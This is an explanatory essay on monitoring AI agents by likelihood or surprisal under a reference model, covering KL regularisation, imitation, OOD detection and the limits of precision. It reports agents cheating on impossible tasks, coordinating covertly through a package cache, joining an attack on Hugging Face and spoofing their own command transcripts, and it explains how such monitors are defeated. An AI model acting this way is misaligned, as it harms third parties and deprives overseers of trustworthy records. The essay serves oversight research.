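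Ren and colleagues propose measuring familiarity inside the model instead. As a language model reads or writes, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. They average these lists over a whole text to get a single vector $z$, and fit one normal distribution to the vectors of familiar texts and another to those of a broad collection of web text. The score is

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

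where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for familiar texts, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those for web text. Each term is a squared distance that allows for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. A high score means that the text is further from the familiar texts than from text in general.

This relative Mahalanobis distance, computed on the summaries, had an AUROC of 0.958 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and above 0.99 for Reddit, forum and chat text. A simple classifier trained to distinguish familiar vectors from those of web text did slightly better on the news articles, at 0.989. Both methods still rely on likelihood to some extent. Up to constants, the distance is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between two normal distributions, so it combines a background model with a change of representation. The representation probably accounts for much of the distance's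 performance, since it reflects what a text is about more directly than its token probabilities do.

Both methods failed on legal text in translation. Computed on the input, the AUROC was 0.39 for the distance and 0.49 for the classifier. The legal text shared 48.8% of its distinct words with the training data, the highest proportion of any test set, which may explain the failure. The model also translated the legal text well, so failing to flag it did no harm if the purpose was to avoid bad translations, but it would have mattered to someone who needed to know when the source of the text had changed. Both methods also need the model's internal representations, so a company that rents its agent would have to run an open model over the trajectory instead.

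### A better model can be a worse detector

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that likelihood is the wrong quantity, however well one estimates it. Most of their paper criticises detectors built from classifiers, but they reach much the same verdict on generative models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item $x$ is unfamiliar are proportional to

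$$\frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where the denominator is its density under the familiar distribution. Knowing only the denominator leaves the ratio undetermined. An item can be improbable among familiar data and even more improbable among unfamiliar data.

They illustrate this with one-dimensional data. Familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data is centred at 0 and assigns the same surprisal to −2 as to 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very poorly, but its surprisal then rises steadily from left to right. This is the ideal ranking for this problem, and it raises the AUROC to 0.921.

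Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to an image classifier's internal features for ImageNet photographs, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the estimated covariances with cruder ones. Detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images improved steadily as the fit got worse. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that gave new faces higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. A diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image generator, also failed badly at detection when they used its training loss as the score. They conclude that generative models are not a principled solution to OOD detection. They think typicality is closer to what people want, but it has several definitions that can give very different results, and the choice among them may be arbitrary.

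In Li and colleagues' example with a single number, the badly fitting model outperforms the correct one only if the unfamiliar values are on the right. If those values had a mean of −2, the badly fitting model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The correct model is therefore the better choice for someone who has no idea what unfamiliar data will look like. The example does show how much it helps to know, and Li and colleagues accordingly call for methods that estimate the probability that an item comes from a different distribution. They also admit that examples of "anything else" have to resemble what will actually turn up, which is often unrealistic to expect. A monitor built on their advice would need some description of the unfamiliar behaviour in advance, and likelihood had appealed to people largely because it did not seem to require one.

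## How a model of good behaviour can find bad behaviour probable

The argument's third premise is that misaligned behaviour is unlike what the reference model learned. This premise can fail even when every training example is good. No set of examples covers every situation, and the model still has to assign probabilities in the situations they leave out, where it can give misconduct a moderate probability.

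*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in training rather than monitoring. An agent that maximises an imperfect reward too well may do something its designers did not intend. A common precaution is KL regularisation, which penalises or limits how far the agent's policy diverges from a trusted policy. The paper argues that this precaution becomes unreliable when developers replace the trusted policy with a model that predicts it.

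### Why an imitation constrains less than the original

Suppose trusted administrators never switch off the audit log, but a model trained to imitate them gives that action a probability of 0.001. Write $\tau$ for the administrators' policy, $\beta$ for the imitator and $\pi$ for an agent that always switches the log off. The imitator looks almost perfect, since $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \beta)$ is only $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats. The agent's divergence from the administrators, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, is infinite because they never switch the log off. Its divergence from the imitator, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$, is only $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, so a limit of 10 nats on that divergence would let the agent switch the log off every time.

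Training an imitator makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \beta)$ small, so the imitator gives high probability to what the trusted policy does. It can still give some probability to actions the trusted policy never takes. This is also a problem for a monitor that relies on the imitator, because the action's surprisal is infinite under the administrators' own policy but 6.9 nats under the imitator.

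### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues ask how much probability an ideal imitator would give to unwanted behaviour in a new situation. Their Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the trusted people choose their actions, giving more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well so far. The hypotheses are all the programs that could generate such predictions, and a program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favours simple explanations. This ideal is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

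The theorem also needs a utility function $U$, such as the sum of an agent's rewards, and an event $E$ that happens for the first time after a history $h$. Let $K$ stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and let $\xi$ be the imitator. Then for any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ from that point on and satisfies

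$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \Delta \text{ bits}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search through possible plans, and the third term covers the search's threshold for accepting a plan. One can adjust $v$ slightly to make this threshold simple. (A bit is 0.69 nats. The published theorem divides $\Delta$ by $\log 2$, but its proof gives the bound shown here.) The theorem doesn't show that $\pi$ is harmful. That conclusion also requires the assumption that near-maximal scores on an imperfect utility function tend to be bad, which Cohen and colleagues defend with earlier work.

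The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with another that makes exactly the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of $U$. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first's. Both make the same predictions before $E$, so earlier evidence cannot change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, the programs that switch at $E$ therefore hold at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Since the imitator averages over all its programs, it gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

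The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, however long, and holds however well the trusted people behaved. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the total divergence would be at most 69 nats, or an average of 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 actions. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. For example, reaching the millionth step is a new event with a very short description.

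### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, they trained agents to play a teacher in a chat with a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies. It was also the policy that the agent had to stay close to. The agent's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, which a separate model scored from 0 to 1. Each chat ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

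The design capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a chat at 10 or 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. These agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies into the transcript. The agents with a budget of 10 nats also became silent more often, but not reliably. In both cases, the first few empty replies used a large part of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so further empty replies used very little of it.

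GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the chats without raising the budget, the divergence per token halved, but the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

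Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations (the proportion that corresponds to 10 nats) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, and infer that Mixtral assigns silence a higher probability than it has among real teachers. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on a guess, because nobody counted how often real teachers do this. They acknowledge that the experiment also leaves part of the argument untested. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple whether or not it is optimal, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it is optimal. Other researchers don't appear to have tested the theorem's claim directly.

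KL regularisation is still useful with today's systems. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without it, but that policies trained on a reward model designed to be cautious did better without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as the usual remedy for agents that exploit errors in a reward, but its own method, which steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate, did better in a range of experiments.

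### From a training constraint to a detector

The bound also applies to monitoring, because it limits how improbable the imitator can find a sequence of actions. After the new event, the total surprisal of any sequence under the imitator is at most $0.69\Delta$ nats more than under the near-optimal policy. If that policy is deterministic, its actions have zero surprisal under the policy itself, so with a $\Delta$ of 100 bits their total surprisal under the imitator is at most 69 nats. Approved behaviour with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per action would pass 69 nats after 139 actions and reach about 500 after 1,000. A monitor that used the sum or the mean would then rate an unwanted run by the near-optimal policy as more ordinary than an approved run of the same length.

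Reinforcement learning with a KL limit searches for whatever earns the most reward within that limit, so it favours unwanted behaviour to which the imitator gives a relatively high probability. A monitor that plays no part in training creates no such preference, and an agent's misconduct may well take a form to which the imitator gives a far lower probability. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators by themselves would probably not cause human extinction, which fits the view that much of the danger comes from the optimiser. A score may stop being informative if it serves as a training target or if the agent has information about it.

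Unlike a limit on total divergence, a monitor can also look for short surprising passages. The silent teachers' divergence was concentrated in their first few empty replies, so a windowed or maximum score might have caught the change. The experiment didn't measure how often acceptable chats contain equally surprising passages, so it's unclear whether such a score would have had a reasonable false positive rate.

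Real imitators may also spread probability over actions much less widely than the ideal one does. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each state, the network predicts a normal distribution over actions. Its variance should grow in unfamiliar states, where the network has little data, but it was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. An action 0.3 away from the mean has 4.5 nats more surprisal than the mean if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 450 nats more if it is 0.01.

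A monitor based on such a network would flag almost everything the agent did in a new situation, including misconduct. New situations are common because an agent's own small errors take it to states that no demonstrator visited, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Rudner and colleagues avoided the collapse with a Gaussian process, a kind of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. That greater uncertainty makes a monitor less likely to flag honest improvisation, but it reduces the chance of flagging misconduct just as much.

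### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is to change the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses an imitator from an earlier paper, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which takes the lowest probability among its leading hypotheses instead of the average:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h).$$

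A hypothesis belongs to the leading set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all hypotheses at least as likely as it, including itself. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0 to switching off the log. The average is 0.07, but the minimum is 0. The minimums usually add up to less than one across all possible actions. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

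If the true description of the demonstrator is in the leading set, the minimum probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's. Any action the demonstrator would never take therefore has infinite surprisal, and a KL limit based on this imitator is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator. The true description stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight, so a small enough $\alpha$ makes the guarantee nearly certain. The theorem assumes that the true description is among the initial hypotheses, which the 2021 paper says is often unrealistic.

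A small $\alpha$ also keeps more hypotheses under consideration, so they disagree more and the imitator asks for help more. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for a travel agent's three clients, using about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs. On most steps no client wanted a restaurant, and the requests came to about 4% of the steps on which one did. The theory guarantees that requests become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the guaranteed limit on that sum is about $2\times10^{50}$ for this example, assuming equal starting weights, which is too large to indicate how many requests to expect.

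In a monitor, a request for help becomes an alarm. The pessimistic score would flag acceptable actions wherever plausible hypotheses disagree about them, and a person would have to check each one. Nobody knows how to compute this score for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the leading set of hypotheses. They are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

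*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that is practical to run. Given $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, the algorithm picks one at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the mean of all $k$ probabilities. If it accepts nothing in $R$ attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is then at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

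One test used 30 prompts and three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm returned no unsafe images, whereas picking a source at random gives one a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. This was an easy case, because the unsafe source gave all its probability to a single image. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain. A monitor that used the lowest probability among several reference models would presumably raise many false alarms for the same reason.

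In the LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter doubted that predictions of normal behaviour break down in new situations any sooner than predictions of reward. Another replied that a reward for curing malaria, for example, still makes sense when the steps towards the cure are nothing a person would have done. A further drawback of a likelihood monitor is that it would flag those steps even if the result were good.

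### How a predictor gets used to misconduct

A model that updates on each action can come to assign a high probability to misconduct within a single run. Suppose a reference model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to the actor being careful and 0.1% to it being careless. A careful actor does something careless with probability 0.001 at each opportunity, and a careless one with probability 0.5. The actor then does three careless things in a row.

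| Careless act | Weight on "careless" beforehand | Probability of the act | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.0015 | 6.50 |
| Second | 33.4% | 0.167 | 1.79 |
| Third | 99.6% | 0.498 | 0.70 |

The first act raises the weight on carelessness from 0.1% to 33.4%, because a careless actor was 500 times as likely to do it. By the third act, almost all the weight is on carelessness, and the model gives another careless act a probability of about one half. The alarm is therefore brief, even though the evidence of misconduct keeps growing.

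The total for the three acts is 9.0 nats, compared with 20.7 under the careful hypothesis alone. For $n$ careless acts in a row it is at most $\ln 1000 + n\ln 2$. The first term comes from the low initial weight on carelessness and is added only once. The theorem's $\Delta$ is the same kind of one-off term, but for a vast collection of programs instead of two hypotheses.

Language models adjust their predictions to the text so far, though they don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses. Mixtral, for example, predicted more silence after a few empty replies. Their training data also gives them many examples of what a careless or dishonest actor does next. A general collection of text is likely to include crime novels, reports of security breaches and stories about machines that deceive their owners. Korbak and colleagues note that language models tend to reproduce undesirable features of their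 training data, including dishonesty and social bias.

A reference model fine-tuned only on approved trajectories has still learned from bad examples in pretraining. Fine-tuning should make misconduct improbable in contexts that resemble those trajectories, but it may have much less effect elsewhere. If an agent reasons that the auditors must not find out what happened, switching off the log is a natural continuation, and the model may give it a high probability. The surprising part is the sentence about the auditors, which a monitor won't see if the agent doesn't write down its reasoning.

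Penalising misconduct in training doesn't remove it from the model altogether. When training uses a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a positive probability to every output that had one in the base model, provided the output's reward is finite. Korbak and colleagues also describe a stricter target, which sets the probability of forbidden outputs to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. But this requires a way to recognise every forbidden output, which is easy for swear words and much harder for misconduct nobody has anticipated.

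### Keeping the alarm from fading

The simplest remedy is to record the highest surprisal in the run, which would preserve the first spike of 6.5 nats in the example. However, long runs by careful actors will often contain a slip too, and the maximum is the same for one slip as for a hundred. The spike also shrinks if the model gives carelessness a higher initial weight. With a weight of 10%, the first act has a surprisal of only 3.0 nats.

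Scoring every action against a fixed context also preserves the evidence from repetition. If the model's weights stay at 99.9% and 0.1%, each careless act has a surprisal of 6.5 nats, and three of them total 19.5. But most actions make sense only in light of earlier ones. A command to delete the files just listed gets a low probability if the list isn't in the model's context. Fixed scoring also keeps flagging acceptable novelties, such as a new tool, whereas a model that adapts would assign high surprisal mainly to the first use.

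The imitator that asks for help avoids part of this difficulty. Each of its hypotheses predicts the next action from the full history, but only the demonstrator's actions change the weights on those hypotheses, so the imitator doesn't treat its own mistakes as evidence about the demonstrator. A language model, by contrast, uses the same text to infer both the situation and what sort of actor it is dealing with. A monitor could try to separate the two by replacing the agent's earlier actions with a neutral description of the server's current state. Someone would have to write that description for every step, or trust another model not to leave out anything important.

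Another LessWrong commenter suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary of the whole run. Each of the silent teacher's later replies is easy to predict, but a summary would show that the teacher ignored the student throughout the lesson. The commenter expected such strange behaviour to produce strange summaries, but said someone would have to test whether a model would give those summaries a low probability.

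## Telling misaligned behaviour from merely unusual behaviour

Even if a reference model had none of these faults and gave every action exactly the probability it has among acceptable runs, its surprisal would measure only how rare the action is. How often agents do something is a separate question from whether their principals permit it, and there are real cases of every combination. The argument links rarity to misconduct through its last two premises, which are that misaligned behaviour is unlike what the reference model learned and that acceptable behaviour seldom is.

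| | Acceptable | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Agents install software packages they are allowed to use | Agents on a shared message board join an attack on another company |
| Unusual | A Go program plays a move that human players almost never would | Agents fake the record of their own commands |

The Go move dates from 2016, and the other three cases come from a single incident in July 2026.

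### A one-in-10,000 move

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game went against conventional teaching. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 9.2 nats. Switching off the audit log in the earlier example had a surprisal of only 6.9 nats.

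This estimate is a likelihood under a model of how people play. Google DeepMind's short project history, *AlphaGo*, says the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing versions of itself. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional player whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, as saying that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations of what a player would choose. A monitor using the same estimates, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, would have flagged the move. It would also have flagged Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which had the same estimated probability and helped him win.

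Useless moves can be just as improbable. About 325 points on the board were empty when AlphaGo chose its move, and experts would presumably have picked most of them less than once in 10,000 times. Likelihood under a model of human play therefore can't distinguish the brilliant move from the bad ones. AlphaGo judged positions with a second network that predicted the winner.

The fourth premise therefore becomes harder to satisfy as agents improve on whoever they learned from. In the Terminal-Bench study, for example, the base models would almost never have produced the trained agents' successful runs. Acceptable behaviour can also be unfamiliar without being clever, and a monitor trained mostly on English may rate a harmless conversation in Swahili as very unusual.

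### An attack that most of the group joined

The case of common misconduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat.

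These agents found they could leave messages for one another in a package repository's cache, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

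How unusual it was to join depends on which agents you count. METR doesn't give the exact number of agents launched, so the first row of this table assumes 35,000.

| Reference group | Share that joined | Surprisal of joining (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents launched | 2% | 3.9 |
| Agents that used the board | 58% | 0.54 |
| 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began | Over 90% | Under 0.11 |

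A detector with a baseline fitted to the agents on the board would have scored the attack as ordinary behaviour. This is an inference from the counts, since METR doesn't report that anyone ran such a detector. The anomaly would have been an agent that refused, like the one described in the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, which judged the activity malicious. Over 90% of the group joined, so staying out has a surprisal of at least 2.3 nats.

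The same attack was highly unusual on Hugging Face's servers, although such conduct was common among the agents on the board. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's anomaly-detection pipeline, which uses language models to sort through security data, first flagged the compromise by correlating several signals.

OpenAI might have done better with a baseline fitted to approved runs from before the incident. But the date would have mattered, because OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A baseline fitted to June's runs could have included use of the boards unless someone had reviewed those runs carefully.

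The incident also provides an example of rare misconduct. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had faked parts of the record. They had found a way to replace part of the system that executes commands, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but "SPOOFTEST" came back immediately.

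Likelihood monitoring should work best here, because the steps that set up the deception were visible in the transcript and few approved runs would contain anything similar. Once the method was in place, though, an agent could make the transcript show any command it chose, and a monitor that scores the transcript would score the fake command instead of the real one.

### Why low likelihood doesn't settle the matter

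Let $M$ mean that a run is misaligned, $A$ that it is acceptable, and $\tau$ the trajectory. Bayes' rule gives the odds of misalignment as

$$\frac{P(M \mid \tau)}{P(A \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\tau \mid M)}{P(\tau \mid A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how common misaligned runs are. The second is a likelihood ratio. A monitor that relies on likelihood alone estimates the denominator of that ratio, $P(\tau \mid A)$, and leaves the other terms unknown. Li and colleagues made this objection about out-of-distribution data.

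In the table, the prior probability of misalignment is 1 in 100,000.

| Trajectory | Log-likelihood if acceptable | Log-likelihood if misaligned | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −100 | −90 | 18% |
| Second | −100 | −130 | About 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| Third | −50 | −38 | 62% |

The first two trajectories have the same surprisal under the model of acceptable behaviour, so the monitor treats them alike. The first might be an agent that looks for passwords and then switches off the audit log, which misaligned agents do much more often than acceptable ones, who almost never do it. The second might be an agent coping with a previously unseen disk fault, which would be even rarer behaviour for a misaligned agent than for an acceptable one. The third trajectory has only half the surprisal of the other two but is the most likely of the three to be misaligned.

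The prior matters as much as the ratio. The first trajectory would have a 96% probability of being misaligned if one run in 1,000 were misaligned, but only a 0.2% probability if one in 10 million were.

The numerator is the hard part, because $P(\tau \mid M)$ averages over every way an agent might misbehave. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of misbehaviour, and only one would produce anything like the first trajectory. If that kind gives the trajectory a log-likelihood of −90, the average is about −97, and the probability of misalignment falls from 18% to 0.02%. Someone who knew in advance which kind to look for would be far more suspicious of the same run.

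Surprisal alone would rank trajectories correctly if a misaligned agent were equally likely to produce any of them, but such an agent would write mostly gibberish. Real misaligned agents write working commands and plausible messages, as acceptable agents do.

### When two cases leave the same record

Sometimes the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the trajectory provides no evidence. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a result of this kind about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides whether a response earns a reward, for example by running a program the model has written against a set of tests. A program can pass the tests and still fail on untested inputs, and Moya and colleagues call such responses accepted errors.

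Write $R(x,y)=1$ if the verifier accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c(x,y)=1$ if the response is really correct. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. Let $L_t$ be the complete training record up to time $t$. It contains the prompts, the responses and the verifier's decisions, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Now compare a world in which every accepted response is correct ($c=R$) with one in which some are errors ($c=c_1$). The record has the same distribution in both:

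$$\mathrm{Law}_{c=R}(L_t) = \mathrm{Law}_{c=c_1}(L_t).$$

Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so changing which accepted responses are truly correct changes nothing in the record. A monitor that raises an alarm on 5% of records without errors will therefore also raise one on 5% of records with errors, whatever its method. This applies to surprisal under the model's own policy too, because the record includes the policy's probabilities.

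Two further results rule out weaker goals. Even when some accepted responses are known to be errors, a monitor can't reliably identify which ones. For any accepted response, some assignment of correct labels is consistent with everything in the record and makes the monitor's verdict wrong at least half the time. No method that uses only the record can guarantee to make errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

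These worst-case results apply to a record with no other information on correctness. A reviewer can see that a program that merely lists the expected outputs is cheating because they know what the task was for. A reference model fitted to trajectories that people have checked also uses information from outside the record. If "approved" means only that a run passed the automatic tests, the model has no such information and learns the accepted errors too.

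Training can also make accepted errors more common. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's responses, and 10% of those are errors. After more training, it accepts 90%, and half of those are errors. The reward has risen, but correct responses have fallen from 54% to 45% of the total. Accepted errors have risen from 6% to 45%, so their surprisal under the model's own policy has dropped from 2.8 to 0.8 nats. Moya and colleagues find that this growth can be self-reinforcing, because errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. The growth isn't inevitable, since learning to give correct responses can also make errors less likely.

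Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses for correctness and use the results in training. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on these partial audits reversed the fall.

### Ten misaligned runs in a million

Even a monitor that does separate the two kinds of run may raise mostly false alarms. Precision is the proportion of alarms that are real. If $b$ is the proportion of runs that are misaligned, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

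$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}.$$

If ten of a million runs were misaligned, a monitor with 45% recall at a 1% false positive rate would catch four or five of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing the false alarms would take about 370 hours for every misaligned run found. These rates are realistic for current methods. Feng and colleagues reached an average recall of 44.8% at a 1% false positive rate by combining a guard model with perplexity and a Mahalanobis distance.

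| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.045% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.3% |
| 0.004% | 40 | 10% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume 45% recall throughout, whereas a stricter threshold normally catches fewer misaligned runs. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the combined method's recall fell to 35.5% when they halved the false positive rate to 0.5%. A false positive rate of 0.004% is also hard to measure. Hyndman and Frazier's rule requires ten approved runs to fall beyond the threshold, so setting a threshold for that rate would take 250,000 approved runs.

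Computer security has faced this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. If recall dropped to 70%, the figure would fall only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall.

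Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, much more than recall, limits what a detector can achieve. He also doubted that people would keep responding to a system that is usually wrong. No one had tested this in computer security, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

The calculation also depends on whether the monitor scores whole runs or single actions. If each of the million runs has 50 actions, and each of the 10 misaligned runs has one bad action, then 10 actions in 50 million are bad. A monitor that scored each action separately and flagged 1% of the acceptable ones would raise about 500,000 false alarms.

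An alarm with a precision of 0.045% still raises the probability that a run is misaligned about 45-fold, from 0.001%. A second monitor with the same recall and false positive rate could then check the 10,000 flagged runs. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would leave about 100 false alarms and two real ones, which people could easily review. But the errors may not be independent. Both monitors might well flag a new backup program, for example, and the second would then repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

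A monitor's precision depends on the base rate of misconduct, which nobody knows for agents in general. The July incident involved 700 of an assumed 35,000 agents, or 2%. At that rate, the same monitor would raise about 9,000 real alarms and 9,800 false ones per million runs, a precision of 48%. But if a likelihood monitor's baseline includes recent runs, misconduct will become part of that baseline as it spreads, and recall will fall just as the alarms become worth checking.

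Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, made a related criticism of machine learning for detecting network intrusions. They described a "semantic gap" between an anomaly detector's reports and what a network operator needs to know. Knowing that traffic is abnormal does little to help the operator decide whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson also stressed how much ordinary network traffic varies. This variation makes harmless anomalies common, and the work people give agents is probably at least as varied.

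### What a high score measures in workplace logs

A high score can also reflect something other than behaviour. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* tests this on CERT, a set of simulated logs from an organisation in which some workers misuse their access on scripted "incident days". The detector is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on days from workers with no recorded misuse. It scores each day by the mean surprisal of the text describing that day.

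Part of that text is the profile of the day and the worker, and the rest lists what the worker did. The audit kept the model's predictions fixed and changed only which tokens counted towards the score. It measured pooled AUROC, which compares incident days with the normal days of all workers, and within-user AUROC, which compares each insider's incident days with that insider's own normal days and then averages over the 70 insiders.

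| Text that counts towards the score | Pooled AUROC | Within-user AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Including the profile text lowered the within-user AUROC from 0.851 to 0.684. The profile fields contained almost no information about which days were incidents, so averaging over them mostly added noise. Scoring only the behaviour text improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders. These figures measure how well the score ranks days. According to the audit, they don't show better detection at a threshold an organisation would use.

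The pooled measure can mislead even when it gives a similar number, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between days of different workers. A score could therefore do well by picking out unusual people without identifying the days on which they did anything wrong.

The profile still affects the score when it is left out of the scored text, because the model predicts the behaviour with the profile in its context. When the experimenters paired a day's behaviour with another worker's profile, the fine-tuned model assigned that behaviour a lower likelihood, but the base model did not. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model's predictions depend on the profile, so the score partly reflects who the worker is.

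Judging an action by who performs it may be reasonable, since opening the payroll file is normal for an accountant and odd for a gardener. But it means two people can do the same thing and only one of them gets flagged. Agents also have profiles of a sort, such as the instructions that describe their role and the customer they work for. A monitor that reads these may flag an agent simply because few approved runs had similar instructions.

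Knowing what triggered the alarm might help a reviewer tell these causes apart. Researchers often look for the explanation in patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on incident days. The audit removed five of these patterns, and the model then predicted behaviour on incident days slightly less well, so it had been using them. Relative to a control edit, however, the removal worsened its predictions less on incident days than on matched normal days. The patterns therefore help the model predict office work in general, and their presence in an explanation would be poor evidence of misuse.

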